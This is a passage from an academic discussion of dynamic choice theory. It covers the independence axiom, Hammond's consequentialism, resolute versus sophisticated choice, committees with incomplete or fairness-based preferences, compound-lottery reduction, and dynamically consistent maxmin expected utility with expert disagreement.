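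We can put both choices in one tree. The bettor enters a draw that she has a one-in-four chance of winning. If she loses, she gets nothing. If she wins, she reaches a decision node, where she can take 3,000 or an 80 per cent chance of 4,000. Before the draw, a plan to gamble gives her a 20 per cent chance of 4,000, and a plan to take the money gives her a 25 per cent chance of 3,000. She prefers the first, so she plans to gamble. But if she wins the draw, she now prefers the money, because she values the gamble at 2,400.

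To keep to her plan, she has to turn down 3,000 for a gamble she values at 600 less. She could avoid this conflict by changing her preferences to fit the plan, which is how Wlodek Rabinowicz describes resolute choice in *Om Seidenfelds kritik av sofistikerade brott mot oberoendeaxiomet* (1995), a Swedish paper about violations of independence. She would then prefer the gamble after winning the draw, but would prefer the money if someone offered her the same two options without a draw.

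A committee that keeps to an undominated plan needs neither remedy, because its members satisfy independence. Suppose both members give 4,000 a utility of 1, but member 1, who is more cautious, gives 3,000 a utility of 0.9 and member 2 gives it 0.7. At the decision node, member 1 prefers the 3,000 (0.9 against 0.8) and member 2 prefers the gamble (0.8 against 0.7). Before the draw, each expected utility is a quarter as large, so the members disagree in the same way. If the committee plans to gamble and does so after winning the draw, it overrides member 1, but the committee as a whole did not prefer the 3,000. If both members had preferred the 3,000 at the node, both would also have preferred the plan to take it.

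This committee can also produce the common-ratio pattern. It is willing to take either option from each pair, so it may take the 3,000 from the first and the chance of 4,000 from the second. People who choose this way might therefore have preference gaps and still satisfy independence. But the committee could just as well do the reverse, so the gaps don't explain why so many people choose the certain prize in the first pair and the bigger prize in the second.

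### Which principle people violate

The first pair of options and the second are the two ends of a series of five situations:

1. You choose between 3,000 and the 80 per cent gamble.
2. You make the same choice after winning a draw with a one-in-four chance.
3. You have to say before the draw which you will take if you win.
4. You choose between two lotteries, each with two stages and nothing left to decide.
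5. You choose between a 25 per cent chance of 3,000 and a 20 per cent chance of 4,000.

Anyone who prefers the money in situation 1 and the chance of 4,000 in situation 5 must change her mind somewhere in between. Subtree consistency rules out a change between situations 1 and 2, and reduction rules out a change between 4 and 5. Timing independence rules out a change between 2 and 3, because it requires her to choose the same way before the draw as after it.

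Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998), in *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect*, classified explanations of the effect by which of four principles of dynamic choice they reject, and ran an experiment to test the principles. Such an experiment is harder to design when the subjects are paid. A common method is to ask each person several questions and pay her for one chosen at random, but this turns the whole session into a decision tree with a random draw in it. To interpret the answers, the experimenter has to assume that people answer each question as if it were the only one, which is close to what the experiment is supposed to test. Cubitt and colleagues used real money without presupposing any of the principles.

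They found that people violated timing independence, which most existing theories of dynamic choice include. Situations 2 and 3 have the same feasible set, so a person who chooses differently in them violates Hammond's consequentialism, though she can still satisfy subtree consistency. The bettor chooses differently if she ignores her history or looks ahead, but not if she keeps to her plan. The result is therefore evidence against the theory that people generally carry out whatever plan looked best before the draw.

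Later evidence complicates this. In *When Allais meets Ulysses* (2014), Nebout and Dubois found that the level of the probabilities had an important effect on violations of reduction and dynamic consistency, while the size of the prizes mattered for violations of consequentialism (in the sense of subtree consistency). More than a quarter of their subjects satisfied independence but violated two of the dynamic principles.

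That is possible because two switches can cancel out. Someone might switch from the money to the gamble between situations 2 and 3 and switch back between 4 and 5. Her choices in the first and last situations would then look like those of an expected-utility maximiser, and only the situations in between would show that she wasn't one. So experiments with single choices can miss many of the people who violate Hammond's assumptions.

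### What the bettor loses

Rabinowicz uses several decision trees to show what can happen to agents who violate independence. The trees are based on an example from the economist Maurice Allais, in which the agent prefers a guaranteed million dollars to a 10/11 chance of five million, but reverses that preference when each is available only with probability 0.11. The trees work equally well with the bettor. I assume that a guaranteed bonus or fee changes the value of any option by its own amount.

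In the first tree, the bettor can commit herself before the draw to taking the 3,000 if she wins, and receive a bonus of 10 whether she wins or loses. She values this offer at 910. If she ignores how she will choose later, she turns it down because she plans to gamble, and she values that plan at 1,040. But if she wins the draw, she takes the 3,000 instead of gambling. She ends up with 3,000 after a win and nothing after a loss, in both cases 10 less than if she had accepted the offer.

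The committee that ignores its history may also take a loss, such as A-minus in Tree 1, but its preferences never require it to. The bettor strictly prefers one option at each of her two decisions, and she is certain to lose if she follows those preferences.

Looking ahead solves this problem for the bettor. She predicts that she would take the 3,000 after a win, so she sees that the plan to gamble isn't open to her and accepts the bonus.

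In the second tree, the bettor can pay 10 before the draw to commit herself to the gamble if she wins, giving up the option of taking the 3,000 instead. She values this at 1,030. Without the commitment she would take the 3,000, which makes entering the draw worth 900, so she pays. Yet she could have had the same gamble for free by entering the draw and then choosing it. She would also pay up to 140 to avoid learning the result of the draw before she chooses, because choosing without knowing it lets her keep the plan she values at 1,040.

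According to Rabinowicz, a defender of foresight can accept all this. A dominating alternative matters only if the agent would carry it out, and the bettor knows she wouldn't. On this view, it is a prejudice to think that more freedom or information can never harm a sensible person.

The committee that looks ahead can't fairly criticise her, because in Tree 2 both of its members would also pay to replace their later choice with a coin toss between A and B.

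The third tree is more awkward for the bettor. If she wins the draw, she can choose between the gamble and nothing if she paid 10 beforehand, or between the gamble and 3,000 if she didn't. Looking ahead, she again values paying at 1,030 and not paying at 900, so she pays. But whatever the result of the draw, she will regret paying as soon as she learns it. If she loses, she is down 10 for nothing. If she wins, each of her options is worse than either of the options she would have had without paying.

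Rabinowicz replies that the regret needn't last. If she pays, wins the draw and then wins the gamble, she has 3,990, whereas she would have taken the 3,000 if she had not paid.

### Seidenfeld's test

The third tree differs from the one that the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld used in *Decision Theory Without "Independence" or Without "Ordering"* (1988), but it illustrates the same problem. He was answering what he called a "familiar argument", that we should give up independence to allow choices like Allais's. He thought it better to give up the ordering.

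Seidenfeld bases his argument not on regret but on requiring an agent's decisions in a tree to satisfy a condition that Rabinowicz calls dynamic substitution. If we replace a move in a plan with an equally good move at the same decision node, the new plan must be acceptable exactly when the original was. An agent that violates this condition is sequentially incoherent in Seidenfeld's sense.

The bettor violates it in the third tree. She values the gamble at 2,400, so at a decision node she is indifferent between the gamble and 2,400 in cash. Suppose we replace the gamble with 2,400 in cash in the part of the tree that she has to pay to enter. After paying and winning the draw, she would take the cash, just as she would have taken the gamble. But paying would now give her a 25 per cent chance of 2,400, less the fee, which she values at 710 (2,400 × 0.3 − 10). Not paying is still worth 900,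 so she no longer pays. Her first move has changed, even though we replaced the gamble with something she considers exactly as good.

Seidenfeld contrasts such agents with those who follow Levi's decision theory, which allows preference gaps. Under Levi's rule, often called E-admissibility, an agent accepts an option if it has the highest expected utility on at least one pair of a probability and a utility that the agent hasn't ruled out. A committee following this rule accepts an option if it is best for some member.

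A committee that follows Levi's rule satisfies dynamic substitution. Two options are equally good for the committee only if they are equally good for every member. If we replace one with the other at some decision node, each member's expected utility from the whole plan stays the same, because each member maximises expected utility. A plan that was best for some member is therefore still best for that member. The same reasoning works for a committee that accepts any undominated option.

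The argument depends on the options being true ties. Dynamic substitution doesn't cover replacing B with A-minus, because the committee has a gap between them, not a tie. That replacement can change what the committee should do. If the alternative is A, B is acceptable but A-minus isn't. The committee satisfies dynamic substitution partly because the condition doesn't cover pairs like this.

With only two options, Levi's rule and the undominated rule agree, except when a member is indifferent. So if the committee applies Levi's rule afresh at each node, it can still end up with A-minus in Tree 1 and is still caught in Tree 2. It is sequentially coherent by the standard Seidenfeld uses, but it violates Hammond's consequentialism.

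The rules can differ when there are three options. An option worth 2 to each member is undominated alongside A = (4, 1) and B = (1, 4), but Levi's rule excludes it because it isn't best for either member or on any weighted average of their utilities. If the third option were instead worth 3 to each, it still wouldn't be best for either member, but it would be best for a third member whose utilities were the average of theirs.

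This third member agrees with the first two whenever they agree, so adding it changes none of the committee's preferences between pairs, but it does change what Levi's rule accepts. In *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane show that rules of this type distinguish between any two sets of probabilities, which comparing options in pairs can't do.

### The exchange about equally good options

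The journal published two comments alongside the article, McClennen's *Ordering and Independence* and Hammond's *Orderly Decision Theory*. The *Editors' Note* describes McClennen as preferring to give up independence and Hammond as opposing any weakening of subjective expected utility theory. Hammond's theorem gives no reason to favour giving up completeness over giving up independence, or the reverse, since the bettor and the committee each violate his assumptions in some tree.

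McClennen objected that dynamic substitution begs the question. The bettor is indifferent between the gamble and 2,400, but she prefers a one-in-four chance of the gamble (1,040) to a one-in-four chance of the cash (720). She already denies that equally good prizes are interchangeable at chance nodes, so she has no obvious reason to treat them as interchangeable at decision nodes.

The objection shows how much the choice of test matters. Dynamic substitution is close to independence, which the committee satisfies and the bettor violates. If the test were confined to trees without chance nodes, the bettor would pass, because it has an ordering and so satisfies all of Hammond's assumptions there. The committee would fail because of its choices in Trees 1 and 2.

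In his answer, Seidenfeld tried to derive dynamic substitution from three assumptions that an agent like the bettor already accepts. They are that her preferences stay the same as she moves through the tree, that her acceptable plans are always the best ones in a single ordering, and that she works backwards from the tips, considering only plans that she would carry out.

Take two plans, one to enter the draw and gamble after a win, and the other to enter the draw and take 2,400 in cash after a win. The proof then goes as follows:

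1. Put both plans in a tree where the only alternative is something worse than either. Since the gamble and the cash are equally good, both are acceptable at the later node.
2. The plans are otherwise identical, so working backwards leaves both acceptable at the start, and the worse alternative unacceptable.
3. If acceptable plans are always the best in one ordering, two plans that are acceptable together must be equally good.
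4. Indifference is transitive in an ordering, so the plans remain equally good after any number of such replacements. Equally good plans are either both acceptable or both unacceptable.

Rabinowicz argues that the proof fails, and that where it fails depends on what the bettor expects to do when two later options are equally good. He considers three possible expectations.

- She expects to follow her plan unless she has a reason to depart from it. Both plans are then feasible, but she values the first at 1,040 and the second at 720. Only the first is acceptable, so step 2 is false.
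- She expects to choose at random between equally good options. She can't count on carrying out either plan, so neither is feasible and neither is acceptable. All she can plan is to enter the draw and then take one or the other. Step 2 is false again.
- She counts a plan as feasible if she might carry it out, and values it by what is likely to happen if she starts on it. Both plans then lead to a 10 per cent chance of 4,000 and a 12.5 per cent chance of 2,400, so both are acceptable and step 2 is true. But the value of a plan now depends on what else is available at the later node, which undermines the assumption of a single ordering.

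To see the problem in the third case, suppose the bettor values the mixture of the gamble and the cash at 880, and the alternative to entering the draw is worth 730. If both options are available after a win, the plan to take the cash is acceptable. If we remove the gamble, starting on that plan leads only to a 25 per cent chance of 2,400, which is worth 720, so the plan becomes unacceptable. If we remove the cash instead, the plan to gamble stays acceptable. Rabinowicz concludes that an agent who looks ahead can give up dynamic substitution.

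The first possibility is much like the committee's policy of keeping to its plan unless it prefers to depart from it. The committee can use this policy wherever its members disagree, but the bettor can use it only where her later options tie. It doesn't help her carry out her original plan to gamble, because after winning the draw she strictly prefers the 3,000.

Ties are also easily broken. Suppose someone adds a penny to the 2,400. The bettor now prefers the cash after a win and knows she will take it, so the extra penny makes entering the draw worth about 720 to her instead of 1,040. If a committee's later options are truly tied, an extra penny can't have this effect, because no member cared which of them the committee took.

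This helps explain why the two sides went on to argue about stable preferences. In 2000 Seidenfeld replied that his proof was meant only for agents whose preferences stay the same throughout, and that Rabinowicz had neglected this assumption. Rabinowicz (2000) answered in *Preference stability and substitution of indifferents* by clarifying what stability means. The bettor who follows her plan and takes the gamble would still switch to the cash for an extra penny, which is usually how we recognise indifference, even though she may seem to have acquired a preference for the gamble. If stability requires only that she pass this test at the node, her preferences are stable and the proof still fails.

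Rabinowicz favours what he calls wise choice as a response to violations of independence, rather than always relying on foresight alone. In wise choice, the agent looks ahead but can also adapt its preferences, to varying degrees, to a plan it has adopted. He also mentions a difficulty with backward induction in longer trees. The agent has to trust its later self to choose rationally even at nodes it could reach only by having chosen irrationally, and such trust doesn't seem very reasonable.

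### Sure losses and Steele's replacement for Hammond's argument

In *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?* (2010), the philosopher Katie Steele compares two generalisations of subjective expected utility theory: cumulative prospect theory, which relaxes the independence axiom, and Levi's theory, which relaxes at least the ordering axiom. She criticises Hammond's consequentialist argument for the axioms and proposes a related one that she thinks achieves his aims better. Her argument resembles a diachronic Dutch book, a series of bets offered at different times that an agent finds acceptable individually but that together guarantee it a loss.

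An argument from sure loss has an advantage over Hammond's, because a sure loss is bad by the agent's own standards, whereas the search committee violates Hammond's condition without being harmed.

Whether a sure-loss argument counts against the committee depends on whether it considers only losses an agent is forced to take or also losses the agent is permitted to take. If only forced losses count, the argument counts against the bettor who ignores her future behaviour in the tree with the bonus, but never against the committee. If permitted losses count too, it also counts against a committee that ignores its history, but not against one that keeps to an undominated plan in a tree it foresees.

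Steele recognises that some people deny that sure losses matter. The sophisticated bettor might be one of them, since she holds that the plan that would have made her better off was never open to her. According to *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?*, the argument that distinguishes giving up independence from giving up the ordering becomes relevant for these people. Steele thinks the crux of this argument is how we should model an agent's future choices between branches that it is indifferent between. She thinks that critics have misidentified this crux, and that the argument is much more persuasive when we read it her way. She also considers how someone might still resist its conclusion.

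Her reading makes the exchange less of a stalemate. McClennen's objection applies to dynamic substitution as a bare principle, but even an agent who rejects that principle has to say what she expects to do when her later options tie. The bettor's answer can change the value of the whole tree by hundreds, although by her own account it makes no difference once she reaches the node. A committee also has to predict what it will do when it faces a gap. In Tree 2 that prediction matters a good deal, but there the members actually disagree about the options.

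Keeping independence may also have a drawback for agents with incomplete preferences. For example, a committee whose members maximise expected utility prefers a fair coin toss between A and B, worth 2.5 to each member, to a certain option C, worth 2 to each, even though it prefers neither A nor B to C. This violates a principle Lederman proposes, Negative Dominance, under which an agent should prefer one lottery to another only if it prefers some possible result of the first to some possible result of the second. Lederman proves that this principle conflicts with independence when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of outcomes.

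## Committees that share chances fairly and the reduction of lotteries

A committee can break Hammond's assumptions without having any preference gaps. Suppose its two members agree to rank options by the product of their expected utilities, a rule best known from John Nash's theory of bargaining. Every option gets a single number, so the committee can rank all of them. The product is small whenever either member gets very little, which helps protect both.

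| Option | Member 1 | Member 2 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Y | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Z | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| A fair coin toss between X and Y | 5 | 5 | 25 |

The committee is indifferent between X and Y but much prefers tossing a coin between them to having either one, which violates independence. An equal mixture of X with X is just X, which scores 9, while an equal mixture of Y with X is the coin toss, which scores 25. Since X and Y are equally good, independence requires the two mixtures to be equally good. The members are expected-utility maximisers, and the violation comes only from the way the committee combines their preferences.

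This committee needs a zero point for each member's utilities, but not a rate of exchange between them. If we multiply all of member 1's utilities by ten, every product becomes ten times larger and the ranking stays the same. But if we add 2 to all of them, Y scores 27 and Z scores 24, so the committee now prefers Y. In Nash's theory, zero is the utility a member gets if the bargaining breaks down.

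### The mother with one treat

A mother has a treat that she can't divide and two children, Abby and Ben. She would rather toss a coin for it than give it outright to either child. She tosses the coin and Abby wins. Ben points out that, by her own standards, she would do better to toss again. She replies that he has had his chance. The example comes from Machina's *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989), and this version is from *When Fair Isn't Fair* (Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, 2020).

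A product-maximising committee that ignores its history would accept Ben's argument. If the coin lands heads, accepting X scores 9 and tossing again scores 25, so the committee tosses again, and it reasons the same way after every later toss. It does so even if each extra toss reduces each member's payoff by 0.1. Ten extra tosses would reduce each member's expected payoff from 5 to 4, which is no better than Z, and the committee would still choose an eleventh.

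The committee can also lose without a second coin. Suppose that after the toss someone offers a settlement that gives each member 3.5. This scores 12.25, so the committee accepts it whichever way the coin lands. Each member ends up with less than the 4 they could have had if the committee had taken Z at the start.

The committee changes its mind because the toss changes how much weight each member carries. Before the toss, each expects 5, and an extra unit for either would add 5 to the product. After heads, an extra unit would add 9 if it went to member 2 but only 1 if it went to member 1. A fixed-weight committee doesn't change its mind this way. With equal weights, it would accept the result of the toss, because X totals 10 and the settlement totals 7. But it would have been indifferent between tossing and taking X outright, so it places no value on sharing the chance.

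Like the mother, the product committee can adopt the toss as its plan and keep to it. But after heads it prefers the settlement to X, so to keep to its plan it must act against its own ranking, as the bettor must when she turns down the 3,000. A committee with gaps can always keep to its plan without acting against its preferences.

Machina answers that the ranking shouldn't ignore risks the agent has already borne. Member 2 had an even chance of 9, which is part of why X is acceptable. According to *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990), Machina argued that the usual case against such agents assumes subtree consistency, a dynamic version of the separability these agents reject. Trautmann and Wakker (2010) apply his idea to fairness. They point out that caring about a fair process, when it differs from a fair outcome, can produce dynamic inconsistency, and that resolute choice removes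 this inconsistency without a device that binds the decision-maker in advance.

This shows that the mother can be consistent, but she also needs a reason to refuse Ben. Bradley and Stefánsson offer one in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*. If she tosses again only when Abby wins, Ben's overall chance of the treat is three-quarters and Abby's is one-quarter, which is less fair than a single toss. Under the product rule, applied from the start, a single toss is also better. A committee that accepts Y after tails but tosses again after heads gives its members expected utilities of 3 and 7, for a product of 21, compared with 25 from a single toss.

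The reason doesn't apply to a mother who would toss again whoever won. Each child would still have an even chance, and the product would still be 25. The policy is fair but gains nothing, and if she applies it after every toss, neither child ever gets the treat.

Bradley and Stefánsson also suggest that having a chance may be good for a person in itself. If so, both children benefit from the toss, even the one who loses. Overriding the result would take that benefit away, so the mother still has a reason to honour the result after the coin has landed.

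### What people do when they can revise

Andreoni and colleagues tested whether people behave like the mother. Each of their 702 subjects divided ten lottery tickets between two poor Kenyan families, after a computer had divided another ten, often very unequally. One of the twenty tickets won, and the family holding it received a $10 donation.

Subjects who chose before the draw mostly evened out the two families' ticket totals. If the computer had given eight tickets to the first family and two to the second, they gave two to the first and eight to the second. Other subjects chose after learning that the winning ticket was one of their own ten. They most often split those ten equally and ignored the computer's tickets, which could no longer win.

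Some subjects made the first kind of choice and were then unexpectedly allowed to revise it once they knew that one of their tickets had won. The most common pattern was to even out the families' total tickets at first and then switch to an equal split of the subject's own tickets. Suppose one family holds all ten of the computer's tickets. A subject who plans to give all of her own tickets to the other family gives each family an even chance. If she later splits her tickets equally, the first family's overall chance was 75 per cent from the start.

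This is how a product committee that ignores its history would behave. But if such a committee foresaw this, it would want to prevent itself from revising. About 40 per cent of subjects did strictly prefer to commit themselves, but about 30 per cent strictly preferred to stay flexible, and the subjects most likely to switch were disproportionately those who wanted flexibility. Andreoni and colleagues think that many of those who chose commitment just wanted to avoid entering their choices twice. Many subjects also gave instructions in advance to split their tickets equally if one of them won.

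They conclude that the most common attitude is a stable preference for a simple rule: treat people equally in whatever situation one now faces. People who follow this rule don't regard the switch as a mistake, so showing them that they have changed the overall odds may not change their minds. The product committee, however, ranks plans by those overall odds, so the switch is a mistake by its own ranking.

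### Evaluating a tree one stage at a time

Economists often derive independence from subtree consistency, dynamic consistency and reduction. The argument is like Hammond's proof, but it uses dynamic consistency instead of his consequentialism to link the agent's later choice to the plan it preferred at the start. Karni and Schmeidler (1991) showed in *Atemporal dynamic consistency and expected utility theory* that dynamic consistency is equivalent to independence for an agent that satisfies subtree consistency and reduction.

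A product committee must therefore give up at least one of dynamic consistency, subtree consistency and reduction. It gives up dynamic consistency if it ignores its history, and subtree consistency if it keeps to its plan. Its remaining option is to give up reduction.

Segal (1990), in *Two-Stage Lotteries without the Reduction Axiom*, considers lotteries whose prizes are tickets for other lotteries. Compound independence requires, roughly, that replacing one ticket with another the agent considers equally good leaves the two-stage lottery equally good, and that replacing it with a better ticket makes the lottery better. Together with reduction and continuity, this condition implies expected utility. But either reduction or compound independence alone is compatible with any preferences over one-stage lotteries. The committee can therefore keep its product rule for single lotteries and evaluate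 longer trees stage by stage.

Suppose that at the root the committee can take Z or have a coin tossed, and that after the toss it chooses between X and Y. It works backwards:

1. After heads, X and Y each score 9, and the same is true after tails.
2. The result after tails is exactly as good as X, so by compound independence the committee can replace it with X.
3. The toss now leads to X either way, so it is worth 9.
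4. Z scores 16, so the committee takes Z.

The committee is now subtree consistent and dynamically consistent. It never makes a plan that it will later want to change, and it never enters the toss, so it has no reason to reopen it. But each member gets 4, while taking X after heads and Y after tails would have given each an expected 5.

The toss is worth 9 only because the committee still has a choice to make after it. If the committee first signs an agreement that heads means X and tails means Y, then tosses the coin with no choices left to make, the agreement is an ordinary lottery and scores 25. So if Z weren't available, the committee would accept a loss of up to 2 for each member to have the toss after the decision instead of before it, since (5 − 2) × (5 − 2) is 9.

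The committee could remove this sensitivity by averaging the products at every chance node, including the last. The toss then scores 9 whenever it happens. But this committee still accepts reduction, because it is an expected-utility maximiser whose utility from each final outcome is the product of its members' utilities. It therefore satisfies all of Hammond's assumptions. Andreoni and colleagues describe a decision-maker of this kind, who is always content to stick with her first choice. She is also indifferent between tossing a coin for a prize and giving it directly to either of two equally deserving people, so she doesn't value fair chances.

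### Who has reason to care about stages?

Some agents may reasonably care when uncertainty is resolved. In *Time, Hope, and Independence*, Faria (2016) defends a preference for leaving it unresolved, because this lets a person hope for longer. She uses a model by David Kreps and Evan Porteus in which utility can depend on when uncertainty is resolved as well as on the consequences. The model keeps dynamic consistency but violates a reduction axiom. Faria thinks this violation is acceptable when time passes and hope matters.

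Other people may prefer to learn the outcome all at once. Dillenberger (2009), in *Preferences for One-Shot Resolution of Uncertainty and Allais-Type Behavior*, studies an agent that evaluates lotteries stage by stage and always prefers any compound lottery to be resolved in a single stage. He proves that this preference is equivalent to a property of choices among ordinary lotteries that is associated with Allais-type behaviour. Someone who overweights a sure prize in a single draw may therefore also dislike learning a gamble's outcome a little at a time.

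There is experimental evidence that attitudes to stages go together with attitudes to unknown odds. In *Ellsberg Revisited* (2007), the economist Yoram Halevy asked people to value bets on the colour of a ball drawn from each of four urns, all containing ten balls that were red or black:

- The first urn held five of each colour.
- The second held an unknown mixture.
- For the third, a draw from the numbers 0 to 10 decided how many balls were red.
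- For the fourth, a draw decided whether all the balls were red or all were black.

Someone who reduces compound lotteries should value the first, third and fourth urns equally, because each gives an even chance of either colour overall. Halevy found that people who valued these three equally generally gave the same value to the urn with the unknown mixture. People who valued the two-draw urns differently from the first tended to value the unknown urn differently from it too. The association doesn't show which attitude causes the other, but it suggests that people who dislike unknown odds may be thinking of them as a lottery in stages.

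This fits Bradley and Stefánsson's recommendations. They think an agent that dislikes unknown odds can best avoid dynamic inconsistency by giving up reduction, because what it learns between the stages changes how much it knows about its chances. They say the same of someone who wants to avoid risk or regret. But they don't recommend giving up reduction to someone who wants to share chances fairly. If she works backwards and doesn't consider herself bound by the result of the toss, she never tosses the coin. They consider this too pessimistic about our ability to use coins to treat people fairly.

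The objection is stronger against the product committee. Its members are expected-utility maximisers who care only about their own results. Each values the toss at 5 whether the coin lands before or after the committee decides, so neither spends longer hoping, fears bad news or learns anything useful in between. When the committee takes Z, it turns down something both members prefer, only because of how it evaluates the tree. A committee would have a better reason to give up reduction if its members disliked waiting for results.

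Rejecting reduction may not be enough to escape expected utility. Segal considers several strictly weaker replacements for reduction and shows that expected utility can be derived from axioms that don't include it. An agent that rejects reduction to escape expected utility must therefore also be ready to reject some weaker and perhaps more plausible conditions on how stages combine.

### Putting fairness into the consequences

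Hammond could reply here as he did to Sen, by including fairness in the description of the consequences. A treat that Abby wins in a fair toss is then a different consequence from a treat that her mother simply gives her. After the toss, the mother compares a treat fairly won with a treat awarded by overturning a fair result, so she has no reason to toss again.

We can do the same for the committee. Suppose the committee as a whole assigns a utility of 25 to each of "X, after a fair toss" and "Y, after a fair toss", 9 to X or Y without a toss, 16 to Z, and 12.25 to the late settlement. If it maximises expected utility, it chooses the toss, and after heads it accepts X rather than the settlement. It satisfies subtree consistency, dynamic consistency and reduction, because the history that used to influence its choice is now part of the outcomes it chooses between.

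But the same method works for any preferences over lotteries that we can represent with numbers. We label each prize with the whole lottery it came from and set its utility to that lottery's value. Every possible result of a lottery then has the same utility, so the lottery's expected utility equals the value the agent already gave it. The bettor, for example, would value both "4,000, from a 20 per cent chance" and "nothing, from a 20 per cent chance of 4,000" at 1,040. She now counts as an expected-utility maximiser, and independence no longer rules out any preferences she might have.

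Faria similarly complains that defenders of standard decision theory can always explain away a conflict by saying that the agent faces a different problem from the one in the model. She doesn't think any argument can fully refute this strategy. She objects to it mainly because of what she calls global properties, such as certainty and hope, which belong to an action as a whole and arise from all its possible outcomes together. Fairness in a coin toss seems to be another such property. The outcome in which Abby has the treat is neither fair nor unfair by itself. The toss is fair because Ben would have had the treat if the coin had landed the other way.

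Defenders of redescription can limit when it is allowed. Faria considers the philosopher John Broome's version the most defensible. Broome allows us to treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The mother passes this test if a fair procedure is worth caring about. The bettor has a harder case to make, because she must explain why 3,000 is a different prize when won against longer odds.

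The committee with preference gaps might use the same device and treat "A-minus, after turning down A" as a different consequence from A-minus. It could then refuse A-minus in Tree 1 without violating subtree consistency. But neither member cares which options the committee has turned down, so to pass Broome's test the committee would need a value that neither member holds. The product committee has the same difficulty with fairness, since each member cares only about their own result. Redescription suits the mother better than it suits either committee, because fairness is one of her own aims.

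With such a limit, redescription no longer makes the theory empty, but the theory depends on a prior judgement about which differences matter, which the theorem doesn't provide. Two people who accept all of Hammond's conditions could still disagree about whether the mother should toss again, because they disagree about whether a past chance is something a person still has.

As with the polite guest, redescribing the outcomes requires trees that couldn't exist, and here they include trees used to prove independence. Hammond's proof mixes each consequence with others in any proportion. If one consequence is "X, after a fair toss between X and Y", there must be a tree in which the committee has a 90 per cent chance of it and a 10 per cent chance of "Y, after a fair toss between X and Y". But the toss isn't fair if X has a 90 per cent chance. Bradley and Stefánsson note that building a past chance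 process into an outcome arguably goes against the spirit of consequentialism. Hammond's proof has a more specific problem, because the description that makes the mother consistent also rules out trees the proof needs.

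## Limiting the trees or enlarging the committee

Hammond's proof can use any finite tree, so it requires consistency even in situations the agent will never face. Sarin and Wakker (1998), in *Dynamic Choice and NonExpected Utility*, require consistency only in the tree the agent actually faces. In their example, a firm decides whether to make a product, learns whether its unit cost is high or low, and then chooses how to market it without knowing how big the market is. To be consistent in this tree, the firm must rank its marketing plans for the high-cost case without regard to what it would earn in the low-cost case, and vice versa.

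The firm doesn't also have to be consistent in a tree where it learns the size of the market first. If it worked backwards in both trees and gave each plan the same value in both, its ranking would have to satisfy this kind of separability for every event, which is the main step towards expected utility. A firm that will never face the second tree doesn't have to satisfy separability for every event.

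A committee with preference gaps could also benefit from a smaller domain of trees. It could choose new weights for its members in each tree, and it would violate Hammond's assumptions only when we compared trees. The difficulty is deciding where a tree ends. If the committee treats a swap of A for B and a later swap of B for A-minus as two separate trees, it can still end up trading A for A-minus.

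### Experts who disagree about probabilities

The members of a committee may want the same things but disagree about what is likely to happen. Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2020), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, consider a government advised by such a committee, for example a board of climate scientists. If every expert gives one policy a higher expected utility than another, the government prefers the first. If the experts disagree, the government cautiously values each policy at the lowest expected utility any expert gives it, and chooses the policy with the highest value.

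Economists call this rule maxmin expected utility, or the multiple-priors model. It ranks every pair of policies, so the government has a complete ordering. An earlier theorem by Gilboa, Maccheroni, Marinacci and Schmeidler derives the rule from two conditions. The government must follow the experts when they are unanimous, and it must choose a sure result over an uncertain policy unless all the experts find the policy at least as good.

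These numbers are adapted from Bastianello and colleagues' example. Climate sensitivity, the warming that would follow a doubling of carbon dioxide, may be low, medium or high. Policy J is worth 90 if sensitivity is low or high, and policy K is worth 90 if sensitivity is medium or high. Each policy is otherwise worth nothing. Both experts put the chance of low sensitivity at 1/3, but expert 1 puts medium at 1/6 and high at 1/2, while expert 2 puts medium at 1/2 and high at 1/6.

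| | J now | K now | J after learning "not high" | K after learning "not high" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 75 | 60 | 60 | 30 |
| Expert 2 | 45 | 60 | 36 | 54 |
| Lowest estimate | 45 | 60 | 36 | 30 |

The government chooses K now. But if it learns that sensitivity isn't high, it prefers J, and if it learns that sensitivity is high, the two policies are equally good. So it can tell in advance that, whatever it learns, it will regard K as no better than J.

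Throughout, expert 1 prefers J and expert 2 prefers K. The trouble comes from the rule that combines their estimates. At the start the experts agree about K, because both give medium or high sensitivity a 2/3 chance. Once high sensitivity is ruled out, they disagree about how likely the remaining levels are.

### Rectangular sets of probabilities

The government can avoid this reversal by consulting a larger set of probabilities. Suppose the first news will tell it which of several events has occurred. Take one expert's probabilities for those events, and for each event take any expert's probabilities for what happens next, updated by Bayes' rule. A set is rectangular for that news if every combination of this kind is already in the set. In symbols, for an outcome s in an event E, the combined probability is

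Q(s) = P₀(E) × P₁(s given E),

where P₀ and P₁ may come from different experts, and P₁ may be a different expert for each event.

If there are two experts and the only news is whether sensitivity is high, either expert's chance of high sensitivity can be combined with either expert's odds between low and medium. This gives four combinations, two of which match the original experts.

| | Low | Medium | High | J now | K now |
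|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 75 | 60 |
| Expert 2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 45 | 60 |
| Expert 3 | 1/5 | 3/10 | 1/2 | 63 | 72 |
| Expert 4 | 5/9 | 5/18 | 1/6 | 65 | 40 |

The lowest estimate is now 45 for J and 40 for K, so the government chooses J at the start. It also prefers J after learning that sensitivity isn't high. The new experts give the same odds between low and medium as the original ones, so the estimates then stay at 36 for J and 30 for K.

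Epstein and Schneider (2003) proved that an agent using the cautious rule at every stage is dynamically consistent if and only if its set of probabilities is rectangular and it updates each one by Bayes' rule. Bastianello and colleagues use this result to enlarge a group of experts. They require the new group to agree with the old one about bets on what the first news will be and about policies once the news has arrived. The new group may also unanimously prefer a policy only if the old one did. The largest group that meets these conditions contains every combination of the old experts' probabilities for the first news with their updated probabilities after it.

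They recognise that the government could instead follow a single expert, but they see no objective way to choose the best one. Enlarging the group keeps every original expert's veto, but the new experts have vetoes too, so agreement among the original experts is no longer enough to settle a choice. Suppose a policy is worth 90 only if sensitivity is low. Experts 1 and 2 prefer K, which they value at 60, to the policy, which they value at 30. Expert 4 prefers the policy, valuing it at 50 and K at 40.

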